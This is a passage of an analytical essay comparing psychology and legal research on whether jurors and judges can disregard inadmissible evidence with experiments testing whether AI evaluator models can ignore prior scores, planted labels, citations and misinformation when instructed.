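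Some experiments omit the version in which the judge admits the evidence, so they can show that an instruction failed to remove all of the bias, but not whether it removed any. Even experiments that include that version usually lack a group that receives the instruction without the evidence. An instruction that only makes jurors more cautious about convicting can therefore seem to have made them disregard the evidence.

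Kassin and Sommers (1997), in *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury*, added a comparison between two reasons for excluding the same evidence. College students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbor. The case against him was weak, but some versions included a recorded telephone call in which he made incriminating statements to a friend. Some students read that the judge had excluded the recording because the police had no warrant for it. Others read that he had excluded it because nobody could make out what the speakers said. The last column shows residual influence (R), calculated from the conviction rates with the first group as the baseline.

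| Version of the trial | Convicted | R |
|---|---|---|
| No recording | 24% | |
| Recording admitted | 79% | 1 |
| Recording excluded, no warrant | 55% | 0.56 |
| Recording excluded, inaudible | 24% | 0 |

Both groups in the lower half of the table were ordered to disregard the recording. More than half of the bias remained when the reason was procedural, but none remained when the reason was that the recording was unreliable. The students were evidently able to reach the verdict they would have reached without the recording, but the order alone was not enough to make them do so.

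However, jurors who hear the explanation about the sound quality learn that the evidence was unreliable from the start, which makes the explanation closer to a retraction than to a bare instruction to disregard. So the experiment does not show that people can fully set aside evidence they still believe.

Wistrich and colleagues describe a similar but less dramatic result from outside the courtroom, a 1994 study by Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt in which students heard unflattering remarks about a teaching assistant and later rated how nice she was on a scale from 1 to 10. Students who had heard nothing gave her 9.33 on average, and those who had heard the remarks gave her 6.58. When the speaker asked students to forget the remarks because she probably shouldn't have made them, the rating was 6.71. When the speaker instead explained that she had been thinking of someone else, it was 8.09.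 By the same measure, about 95% of the bias remained after the request and 45% after the explanation, even though the explanation made the remarks irrelevant to this teaching assistant.

An instruction can also make the bias larger. In one of the earliest experiments, reported by Dale Broeder in 1959, 30 mock juries listened to a recorded trial about a car accident. Juries awarded the injured passenger an average of $33,000 when they learned the defendant had no insurance and $37,000 when they learned he was insured. When the defense objected to the mention of insurance and the judge told jurors to disregard it, the average rose to $46,000. The bias was therefore $4,000 without the instruction and $13,000 with it, which puts R above 3, though this ratio is very imprecise because each group had only about ten juries.

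### What the experiments show together

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 hypothesis tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Evidence that the judge had excluded still moved verdicts toward the side it favored, whether prosecution or defense. They described the remaining effect as small, though "quite robust." These results were more mixed than their prediction that instructions would be ineffective or counterproductive.

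Evidence that favored the prosecution had a larger remaining effect when the judge gave no reason for excluding it or said that it was illegally obtained. The effect was smaller when the judge said that the evidence was unreliable, hearsay (a report of what someone said outside court) or irrelevant to the case. These findings come from many more experiments than Kassin and Sommers's result and agree with it. Jurors are better able to disregard evidence when they have a reason to think less of it, and an explanation of the legal rule may not give them one.

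The studies compared here also differed in other ways, so the reason may not have caused the difference. In 1995, Kerri Pickel tested explanations within a single experiment and got a different result. Her mock jurors disregarded hearsay with or without a legal explanation, but they disregarded a past conviction only when the judge did not explain the ruling.

Steblay and colleagues also found smaller effects when the judge repeated at the end of the trial that jurors must ignore all excluded evidence. Group discussion may help too, but only four of the tests measured verdicts after deliberation.

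A small average effect can hide large effects in particular cases. Sklansky lists 33 published experiments on mock jurors, and the instructions worked in some, failed in others and backfired in a few. Limiting instructions about past convictions or other attacks on a witness's credibility did worst. By his summaries, all seven experiments that tested them found that they had no effect, failed or backfired. Jurors given such an instruction must use the evidence for one question and ignore it for another. The comparison is not entirely fair, because in one of the seven experiments the judge told jurors to use the outcome of an earlier trial only to help identify the robber, which permitted almost exactly the inference that the rule is supposed to prevent.

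### What judges can and cannot ignore

If jurors struggled to disregard evidence because they did not understand or accept the rules of evidence, professional judges should do much better. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 judges at five training conferences, using short written cases. Each judge decided a case that either included or omitted a piece of inadmissible information.

In one case, judges had to set damages for a teacher who had lost his right arm in a collision with a delivery truck. Some judges learned that the teacher's lawyer had demanded a particular sum during failed settlement talks, and the materials reminded them that settlement discussions were inadmissible. A demand for $175,000 still reduced the average award from $1,396,000 to $612,000, and a demand for $10 million raised it from $808,000 to $2,210,000. The medians moved less, from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low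 demand and from $700,000 to $1 million with the high one. Judges thus showed the same anchoring effects that earlier sections described in language models, even though their profession requires them to keep to the record.

Another case involved a consultant who claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Some judges had to listen to a recording of the consultant and his lawyer to decide whether it was privileged. In it, he admitted that he had never asked for the credit. Of the 45 judges who did not hear the recording, 25 (56%) ruled for him. Of the 24 who heard it and excluded it as privileged, 7 (29%) ruled for him. Of the 12 who ordered him to hand it over, 3 (25%) ruled for him, so excluding the recording seems to have made almost no difference.

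That last comparison is weak because the groups are small and the judges chose their own group. Comparing all the judges who heard the recording with all those who did not avoids this problem. Of the 36 who heard it, 10 (28%) ruled for the consultant. Some judges recognized the difficulty of disregarding the recording and wrote on the form that they would withdraw from the case, including one who drew and ticked an extra box labeled "recuse self".

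The judges also failed to ignore an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's past convictions and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing. They did better in two other cases. Knowing what a search had found did not noticeably change their decisions about whether police had enough grounds for it, and they disregarded a confession that police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. According to the blog post *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), 17.7% of the judges who had not heard the confession convicted the defendant, compared with 20.7% of those who had. The difference was not statistically significant, which does not rule out a small effect, but a usable confession would presumably have raised the conviction rate by far more than three percentage points.

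Wistrich and colleagues point out that both successes directly involved constitutional rights. Judges may take those rules more seriously or have more practice applying them. That cannot be the whole explanation, since judges also know and respect attorney-client privilege and had themselves ruled that the recording was privileged. The confession result also differs from that of Kassin and Sommers, whose students kept using evidence when the objection to it was procedural. Evidently, a procedural reason can be enough to make people disregard evidence if they are committed to the procedure.

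Wistrich and colleagues recommend that the judge who supervises settlement talks not decide the same case. They also warn that judges may not be able to tell which information they can safely ignore.

### Motives for using excluded evidence

A juror may understand an order to disregard evidence and still decline to follow it. If the recording shows that a man committed two murders, ignoring it may seem to mean letting a murderer go free because of a missing warrant. The wish for a just outcome explains why Kassin and Sommers found such different conviction rates when the recording was excluded for lack of a warrant and when it was excluded as inaudible. A juror who cares about the truth has a reason to use a recording only if it is reliable.

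Concern for justice can also make people follow an instruction. Monique Fleming, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty reported in 1999 that mock jurors disregarded illegally obtained evidence. Their results suggest that people may do so because the procedure was unfair, even if their judgments become less accurate. In an experiment by Steven Fein and colleagues, jurors disregarded evidence only when they had reason to suspect the motives of whoever introduced it. To predict whether concern for justice will make jurors follow or ignore an instruction, one must therefore know what they consider unfair.

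Reactance, a different motive, is the urge to resist when somebody restricts one's freedom, whether or not the restriction is reasonable. In one experiment outside the law, people who had supported a position largely turned against it after being told that they had no choice but to agree. A strongly worded order to disregard evidence could similarly lead jurors to use it. In a 1977 study by Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery, jurors ignored police testimony when the judge merely ruled it inadmissible, but used it when the judge also admonished them to disregard it.

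Other results do not fit the reactance explanation. In a 2008 experiment by Linda Demaine, jurors followed an elaborate instruction but not a minimal one, although reactance should have made them resist the elaborate one more. The judges' behavior in the film case is even harder to explain this way, because they had excluded the recording themselves and nobody had ordered them to ignore it.

There is also a simpler explanation for some of the cases where an instruction backfires, which is that jurors may just be treating the objection as information, rather than being rebellious or dishonest. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* points out that an objection suggests the lawyer is worried about the testimony, which can make it seem more important. Broeder gave a similar account of the insurance experiment, saying that the fuss over the insurance had emphasized it. John Reinard and Rodney Reynolds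 found in 1978 that sensational testimony biased verdicts only when a lawyer objected to it or the judge excluded it.

### Trying not to think about it

Psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic process theory predicts that an order to suppress a thought can fail even when people want to obey it. The mind has to keep checking whether the thought has returned, which keeps the thought available. When Wegner and his colleagues asked students not to think of a white bear, the students reported thinking of one more than once a minute. After they no longer had to suppress the thought, it came to them more often. The theory predicts that suppression works worst when people are busy with something else, because the deliberate effort to think of other things weakens while the checking continues.

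A trial is demanding, but the theory does not show that jurors who think about evidence will also use it. Sklansky argues that critics of instructions often confuse the two. Judges ask jurors to leave testimony out of their reasoning, not to forget it, which nobody can do on command. A teacher can remember which student wrote an essay without letting that affect the grade.

The results of Kassin and Sommers also limit what ironic suppression can explain. If the order itself made the recording impossible to ignore, it should have done so for both groups, but one group returned completely to the baseline. Students who thought the recording worthless may have had nothing to suppress. In that case, the theory would apply only to evidence that jurors still consider good, where the wish for a just verdict would lead to the same result.

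### Estimating one's own bias

Someone who is willing to obey, and calm about it, still has to work out what the verdict would have been without the evidence. Suppose that a juror would put the probability of guilt at 40% on the admissible evidence alone, which is odds of 2 to 3. A recording then multiplies the odds by 6, to 4 to 1, or 80%. To disregard it, the juror has to divide by 6 again. But jurors do not know this number and have to estimate it. One who thinks the recording only tripled the odds will end at 57%, with 43% of the bias remaining. One who thinks it multiplied them by 12 will end at 25%, well below the original 40%. (The numbers are invented.)

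In their 1994 work on what they call mental contamination, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that people can correct a biased judgment only if they notice the bias, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and are able to adjust their response. Wegener and Petty developed a related theory, in which people correct their judgments according to their own beliefs about how they have been influenced. If those beliefs are wrong, the correction can be too small or too large, or can create a bias where there was none.

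This is the only proposed cause that directly predicts overcorrection, and researchers have found overcorrection in experiments. *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony* (Sommers and Kassin, 2001) reports an experiment in which it was more common among mock jurors who enjoy thinking hard about problems. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence* similarly describes jurors who try so hard to ignore damaging evidence that they lean toward the defendant. The most telling case is a 1998 experiment on pretrial publicity by Jonathan Freedman and colleagues. News reports about the case did not increase the conviction rate, but reports followed by an instruction to disregard them slightly lowered it. The jurors apparently corrected for an influence that the reports had not had.

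Jurors could avoid estimating the bias by setting the recording aside and reweighing the rest of the evidence from scratch. This works only if the recording has not changed how they see the rest. Wistrich and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vague passage about arranging things in piles, which becomes clear once readers learn that it is about washing clothes. After that, they can't read it as if they didn't know. Similarly, a defendant's nervous answer may sound like guilt to jurors who have heard a confession, and may still sound that way after the judge excludes the confession.

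The wiretap experiment shows some sign of this. According to io9's *Experiments Show That A Jury Cannot "Disregard" Testimony*, the jurors did not necessarily think they were relying on the illegal recording, but they often gave other evidence more weight. Carretta and Moreland (1983), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Inadmissible Evidence*, found a further indirect route with 270 students in six-person juries. Excluded wiretap evidence biased both the students' own opinions and their behavior in group discussion, so it could influence a verdict through what jurors said to one another.

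Psychologists often explain such effects with the story model, in which jurors fit the evidence into a coherent account of what happened and then interpret each item in light of it. Some legal scholars conclude that jurors cannot remove an item from the story once it is there. Sklansky replies that jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new witnesses contradict old ones, so the model gives no reason to think they can only add evidence. This is a fair objection to the claim that removal is impossible, but jurors who are told to disregard evidence have to drop part of their story without the replacement that a contradicting witness would provide.

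### The case for imperfect instructions

Sklansky mainly argues that critics judge instructions to disregard evidence by the wrong standard. An instruction that removes most of the evidence's influence may work well enough, given that trials have many other sources of error. Partial success may also be enough when a rule aims to change behavior outside court. For example, police have less reason to search illegally if the results usually carry little weight.

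He also argues that the experiments make instructions look worse than they are, for three reasons besides the missing comparison groups. Most of the studies ask individuals for a verdict without letting them deliberate. Some use instructions that make little sense. In Wolf and Montgomery's study, for example, the lawyer objected that a stakeout "did not legally extend" to what the officer had seen of the defendant. And some researchers treat a statistically insignificant difference as proof that there was no difference.

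Expectations have also affected how people report the results. In a 1973 study at the London School of Economics, an instruction completely removed the effect of a past conviction in both a rape case and a theft case. Some later authors reported that the instruction had worked in only one of the cases, others that it had worked slightly or not at all. Sklansky suspects that journals have also published too few studies in which instructions worked, because psychologists like to show that the law is mistaken about human nature. This is plausible but hard to verify, and a bias toward surprising results could also have favored such studies.

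Sklansky puts considerable weight on deliberation. Jurors who have to give reasons aloud can remind each other that some evidence is off limits. In a 1994 experiment by Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer, an instruction to disregard evidence seemed to work fully for juries that deliberated but only partly for individuals. The deliberating jurors changed their verdicts without changing their private beliefs about guilt, which is all the law requires. Sklansky writes that no evidence suggests deliberation makes jurors less likely to follow instructions. However, Wistrich and colleagues cite a study by Valerie Hans and Anthony Doob in which deliberation increased the effect of inadmissible evidence.

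The argument rebuts the view that instructions are useless. The average results of Steblay and colleagues support it, and giving an instruction is much easier than holding a new trial. The argument is less persuasive for a defendant whose conviction depended on the bias that remained after the instruction. American courts accept this limit in extreme cases. The Supreme Court does not trust juries to disregard an involuntary confession, or to use one defendant's confession against him but not against a codefendant it names. Courts therefore keep such evidence from the jury altogether.

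### Causes that could affect any reasoner

Reactance depends on valuing one's freedom, and rough justice on caring how the case ends. A language model might behave in similar ways because it has learned from text by people with these motives, but the human experiments give no reason to expect it. Tests that put models in the judge's place could show whether they do. If reactance or rough justice led a model to use barred evidence, better wording might fix the problem, as giving a good reason to disregard the evidence did for the students in Kassin and Sommers's experiment.

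Ironic suppression is harder to classify. It depends on a mind that monitors its own thoughts with limited attention, though not on any wish to disobey. A simpler version of the effect needs no such monitoring, because an order to ignore something usually has to mention it again, and the tests by Guo and colleagues showed that such a mention can draw a model back to an outdated value.

The other causes don't require human motives. Any reader can take an objection as a sign that the evidence matters. Any reasoner whose view of the case has changed, even one willing to obey, has to estimate what it would have concluded without the evidence. An evaluator told to ignore an earlier score of 2 out of 5 faces this problem if the score has already affected how serious it thinks a flaw is. It can raise its grade to compensate, but unless it knows how much the score lowered its grade, it may raise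 it too little or too much.

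## Telling an AI evaluator to ignore what it has read

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether an AI judge can ignore an earlier score when told to. They first measured how much the score shifted the judge's judgment without any instruction about it, then added a warning to disregard it.

GPT-5.2 wrote the 20 texts, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and was told to make them competent but not exceptional. Each prompt contained the task, the text and a grading rubric. In one condition, the prompt also included metadata: an attempt number, a note that the text was a revision, and a random prior score below 4, the lowest grade that counted as acceptance. The researchers ran every combination of model, text, condition and sampling setting 100 times, for 192,000 attempted evaluations. The repeated runs make each average precise, but all the results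 come from the same 20 texts.

| Model | Change in average score (scale 0–5) | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The two increases in acceptance are within the margin of error. The acceptance rate matters more in practice than the score, because a rejected text goes back for another revision and returns with another low score attached. The two measures can also diverge, since Gemma-2-9B's average score moved about a quarter as far as DeepSeek-R1's but its acceptance rate fell further.

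The shift also depended on the task. Averaged over the models, it was only −0.05 for code review but between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three tasks. Someone testing a judge only on code reviews could easily conclude that it needed no correction.

The value of the earlier score did not always matter. The researchers chose one piece of creative writing because the effect on it was large. GPT-4.1 gave it an average of 5.00 with a clean prompt, 4.80 when told that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when also shown a prior score. Whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. It seems to have lowered the rating more by indicating that the text had already failed once than by pulling the rating toward a particular number.

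### A warning that removed none of the shift

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested corrections on numerical scores using GPT-4.1 and a single summary. In one added instruction, they told the judge to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, which they described as being "for tracking purposes." In another, they told the judge to analyze the text step by step, one criterion at a time, before scoring it. The last column gives residual influence (R).

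| Added instruction | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Shift | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 1 |
| Disregard warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | 1.07 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 1.48 |

The warning raised both scores by similar amounts, so it removed none of the bias.

Without the warning, each additional point of prior score raised GPT-4.1's grade for this summary by 0.27 points. With the warning, the grade no longer depended on the prior score, but including the metadata still lowered the grade by 0.46 points. If a developer tested the warning by changing the prior score from 1 to 3.9, the grade would hardly move and the warning would seem to work. The developer would find the remaining bias only by comparing the grade with one from a prompt that has no metadata.

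On this text, step-by-step analysis widened the gap between the clean score and the score with metadata by more than chance variation between runs would explain. It raised the clean score by about 0.2 points and left the other unchanged. Perhaps a judge that has seen a low score and must write out its reasons finds more faults to justify that score, though the experiment did not test this. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's work, reasoning reduced the effect of an earlier repair, so there is no general rule about whether it helps.

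All of this comes from one model grading one summary, so it shows that a clearly worded warning can fail completely, but not how often that happens.

### Better results with categories

The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted the 219 compliance messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited. Without a warning, a wrong label from a supposed earlier review reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, the wrong label did not reduce accuracy on average.

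The margin of error on that zero is about 5 points either way, so a substantial part of the original loss could remain. The warning also reduced the share of correct verdicts that switched to the planted label from 10.2% to 4.3%.

The researchers also tested 222 messages that an older classifier had labeled wrongly, this time showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's wrong label. The model gave the same wrong label to 65.8% of these messages without seeing it and to 81.5% after seeing it. The warning cut this increase from 15.8 points to 7.7, so about half of the bias remained. The results for the two sets may differ because of how plausible the labels were. GPT-4.1 rarely chose the planted label on its own in the first set, but in the second it usually made the classifier's mistake even without seeing it.

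Step-by-step analysis helped little with either set. In the first, accuracy still fell by 5.5 points, too close to the original 7.8 to count as an improvement, and 13.4% of the correct verdicts changed to the planted label. In the second, the increase was 15.3 points, almost the same as with no added instruction.

Kapetanovic and colleagues do not explain why the warning worked better on categories than on scores. Part of the reason may be that a category changes only when the influence is strong enough to move the verdict across a boundary, while a much weaker influence can change a numerical score. When Shnaidman asked models to ignore a user's pressure, the results were also uneven, varying by model and test.

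### Less bias but more ties

An instruction can remove a bias and still make the judge less useful. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that compare two answers and may declare a tie. In their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, one answer in each pair displays citations or source labels. Although these are part of the answer rather than a separate note, the instruction likewise requires the judge to keep something it can see from affecting its verdict.

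When two answers had the same substance, GPT-5.5 preferred the one with citations in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. When given a strict instruction, all three correctly declared a tie every time.

The researchers then used 100 pairs in which the plain answer, without citations, was better. Both answers reached the correct conclusion, but a necessary step in the supporting evidence was missing or weakened in the one with citations. Two human annotators independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of the pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the plain answer as the instruction became stricter. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

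| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Do not prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Ignore citations, length and polish by themselves | 99% | 91% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 97% |
| Judge correctness first, then use relevant support to break ties | 99% | 71.5% | 79% | 90% | 43% |
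| Declare a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% | 25.5% | 52% |

We can learn little about the judges' ability from the last row, because its instruction requires a tie. The row above it is more informative, because its instruction explicitly allows the judge to prefer the answer with more complete support. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and Gemma-3-12B in 57%. When told not to reward the appearance of evidence, these judges often overcorrected and stopped rewarding actual evidence too.

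The mildest warning had almost no such side effect, and in one test it was enough to remove the bias in all three commercial models. That test used another 100 pairs, in which the plain answer was only slightly more specific and human annotators mostly called a tie. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse answer with citations in 50.5% of comparisons. With the mildest warning, none of the three models ever chose it.

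Testing a strict instruction only on obvious mistakes would miss the harm it does, because the commercial judges still chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong. The harm also varied with the material. With the instruction in the fourth row, DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the better answer only 46% of the time on 50 pairs of financial calculations, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 94% of the time.

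The judges still noticed the citations. When GPT-5.5 declared a tie between answers with the same substance, 96.5% of its explanations mentioned sources or citations. This fits Sklansky's distinction between forgetting evidence and leaving it out of one's reasoning, although a model's explanation does not prove what determined its verdict.

Zhao and colleagues restored the lost distinctions without bringing back the bias. A first call to the model reduced both answers to a plain record of their claims, reasoning and missing support, and a second call compared the records. All five judges then chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of comparisons, but the method cost more than five times as much as a single call. The first call does some of the judging, since it has to note what support is missing, so the improvement may not come entirely from hiding the citations.

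### Warning a judge or having it review its verdict

A judge can also look for bias after it has reached a verdict. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the model give a verdict, analyze whether a bias had influenced it, and then decide again. They compared this with a warning given in advance that named and described the bias. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven biases, with 500 examples of each.

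Self-critique improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, and the advance warning improved them in 13. Most of the gains were modest. The bandwagon effect, in which the judge sees what a majority supposedly thinks, was the bias most like an earlier verdict. Under that bias, gpt-oss-120b was right 88.4% of the time with neither method, 89.0% with the warning and 92.8% after self-critique.

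The warning worked clearly better against authority bias. In this test, the judge had to pick the right answer when the wrong one came with fabricated citations and references to institutions.

| Model | No help | Advance warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 errors without help. The warning fixed 62 of them, and self-critique fixed 28. In a typical failure of self-critique, the model recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The model had been asked whether its verdict was biased, not whether it was right. Asking a judge to decide again may therefore work better than asking it to check itself for bias.

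Self-critique is also less effective when the evaluator isn't told which bias to look for. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 only whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict, its accuracy on the authority test was 80.8%, just two percentage points higher than with no help.

These figures may overstate how well both methods work. In the authority test, the answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge could improve its score just by distrusting citations. The test had no cases in which the right answer had the citations, where such distrust would do harm. The results of Zhao and colleagues show that this kind of overcorrection happens.

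The two methods also suit different situations. An advance warning reaches the evaluator before it makes a judgment. If the people running the evaluator discover a problem only after the verdict, they would have to start again to give such a warning.

### General orders to correct mistakes

A warning can name a bias only if someone has anticipated it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, tested a broader instruction to correct any misinformation in the user's message. The models were solving mathematics problems, not judging answers, and the message included plausible but wrong equations. The researchers counted only problems that each model had already solved without the wrong equations, to be sure that it knew enough to notice the mistakes.

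GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the eight models, solved 98.0% of these problems when it worked on them again without the wrong equations and 85.6% with them. With the instruction, it solved 96.1% without the equations and 88.2% with them, so R is 0.64, and nearly two-thirds of the bias remained. Ignoring the instruction's effect on clean problems would give 0.79, making the instruction look less effective than it was. The same simplification made the warning look more effective in the experiment on prior scores.

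The instruction helped four of the other seven models, though one only barely, and hurt three. Llama-3.2-90B improved from 56.7% to 69.1%, still far below the 96.4% it reached without the wrong equations. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, fell from 40.7% to 26.8%, even though the share of its answers that attempted a correction rose from 2% to 52%. Almost all of these attempts left some of the errors in place or introduced new ones.

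The researchers also inserted the true equation at different steps in the smaller Llama models' reasoning. It helped most in the first step and less the later it came, presumably because by then the reasoning already relied on the wrong equation.

Feng and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step corrected the mistake. With both this training and the instruction, it solved 95.7% of the problems whether or not the message contained wrong equations. Training could therefore overcome the failure of the instruction alone. These models are old, and a newer one may find a wrong equation without such training. But that ability may not help it disregard an earlier score, which contains no error to find.

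### Models that ignored sympathy without being told

Sometimes a model ignores irrelevant information that sways experienced professionals. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal by a military officer convicted of aiding war crimes. In one version, he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. In the other, he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. For each version, half of the participants read a precedent that favored upholding the conviction, and half read one that favored overturning it.

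The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the officer was unsympathetic. GPT-4o decided the case 25 times in each of the four versions. Although nobody had told it to disregard sympathy, it showed no significant effect of sympathy, but it did respond to the precedent. GPT-4o and the judges differed most clearly when the officer was sympathetic and the precedent was against him. GPT-4o upheld that conviction all 25 times, while only about 40% of the judges did.

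Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o may have missed the details that made the officer sympathetic because it read summaries of the longest documents. Their own account of the materials makes this seem unlikely, since those details were in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. When they told the model to take sympathy into account, it mentioned the officer's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as no excuse.

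The result did not hold for every model or every role. Posner and Saran also tested four models that could read the documents in full, each at two sampling settings. Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic officer at both settings and GPT-4.1 favored him at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him at one setting, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either. Sympathy also affected GPT-4o when it assessed the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge.

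In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary dispute about a car accident. The judge had to choose between Kansas law, which capped the injured passenger's damages, and Nebraska law, which did not. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case reached it 52% of the time, although in some versions the law arguably left them more discretion than this figure implies.

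Sympathy for either party did not affect GPT-5 or any of the seven other models in the follow-up. It did not affect the human judges either, so this result is only weak evidence that the models can resist something that sways people.

The cap on damages is a better comparison. The human judges chose the law without a cap 69% of the time, though it was correct in only 54% of their cases, apparently because they thought it unfair to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. GPT-4o and two Llama 4 models also favored the law without a cap, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. The newer and stronger models in this group were therefore better at ignoring the consequences when deciding which law applied.

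### Why an earlier verdict is harder to ignore

An officer's remorse after a war has little bearing on whether his earlier conduct met the legal definition of aiding a crime, though Posner and Saran note that a judge might treat it as a clue to his state of mind at the time. A model can decide the appeal from the facts, the statute and the precedent, without estimating how it would have ruled if the officer had been less sympathetic.

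An earlier score answers the same question the judge has to answer, on the same scale. Like a first examiner's mark, it is usually informative, so the judge has to give up information it has good reason to believe. GPT-4o's position in the war crimes case was thus more like that of Kassin and Sommers's students with the inaudible recording than that of the students with the clear but illegal one.

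An AI evaluator may also find a rule easier to follow if the rule is familiar. Legal writing constantly repeats that judges should apply the law whatever they feel about the parties, and Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o absorbed this official account of judging from its training data. A model has probably read far less about how to treat a line that gives an earlier score.

Shah and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues in which AI judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, and conclude that the influence of such a signal depends on the task and on the signal's form. A judge that can solve the problem itself can detect a wrong reference answer. The quality of a summary is harder to verify, so an earlier opinion has more influence on the judge.

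A model with suitable tools can also follow an instruction to ignore a detail by sending the question, without that detail, to a fresh copy of itself, which then has nothing to disregard. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had this option. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to ignore a person's race or gender, the questions it sent never explicitly mentioned them. A Qwen model mentioned race in 8% of its questions and gender in 16%.

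### No direct test with inadmissible evidence

No one seems to have published an experiment that shows a language model evidence, excludes it and then compares the model's verdicts with those it gives without the evidence, as researchers have done with mock jurors. The closest studies tested other things. Harrington and Stillwell, in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini mock trials with redacted confessions and found that the models repeatedly failed to interpret the evidence as real jurors do. But a model that imitates jurors badly might still follow an instruction that jurors find difficult. *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 to repeat a mock-jury experiment on sexual assault cases. It varied factors such as the defendant's race and the delay before the victim reported the crime, but not whether the court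 had admitted a piece of evidence.

Kassin and Sommers's experiment would be easy to adapt for models, with an extra group of runs that includes the instruction but no recording. If models weigh excluded evidence as the students did, they should keep using the recording when the only objection is the missing warrant. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied the law strictly in the accident case, which suggests that they might respect the warrant rule even if it made their verdict less accurate, as the professional judges did with the suspect's confession.

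## Retractions and debriefing in people

Jurors told to disregard an illegal recording may still believe what they heard on it, which gives them a reason to use it. People who accept a retraction no longer have that reason, so a retraction should work better than an order to ignore something true. Psychologists have a practical interest in whether it does, because they deceive participants in many experiments, for instance with invented test scores, and reveal the deception afterwards in a debriefing. If the debriefing fails, participants go home with false beliefs that the researchers gave them.

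### False scores on a test of empathy

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, believing that the task measured social sensitivity and empathy. The researchers told each participant that she had succeeded or failed, and later revealed that the results were random. The participants understood and accepted this, but those who had been told they succeeded still rated their ability more highly than those who had been told they failed, and expected to do better in future. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

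In the second experiment, observers watched participants receive their results and overheard the debriefing, and they too kept their first impressions of the participants' ability. Pride might explain why people hold on to beliefs about themselves, but it would not explain this result. An evaluator is usually in the observer's position, because it judges somebody else's work.

The second experiment also compared two debriefings. In the outcome debriefing, participants learned only that the result was false. In the process debriefing, they also learned about belief perseverance, so that they knew what to watch for. The process debriefing removed more of the lasting effect.

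In 2007, Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler tried another improvement, which was to explain how the false feedback worked, including that the test itself was bogus. Participants who learned only that their scores were false still judged their ability partly by those scores, but the fuller explanation removed the effect. One possible reason is that someone told only that her score was random can still believe that the test measures a real ability and that she had seemed good at it.

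### Firefighters and risk

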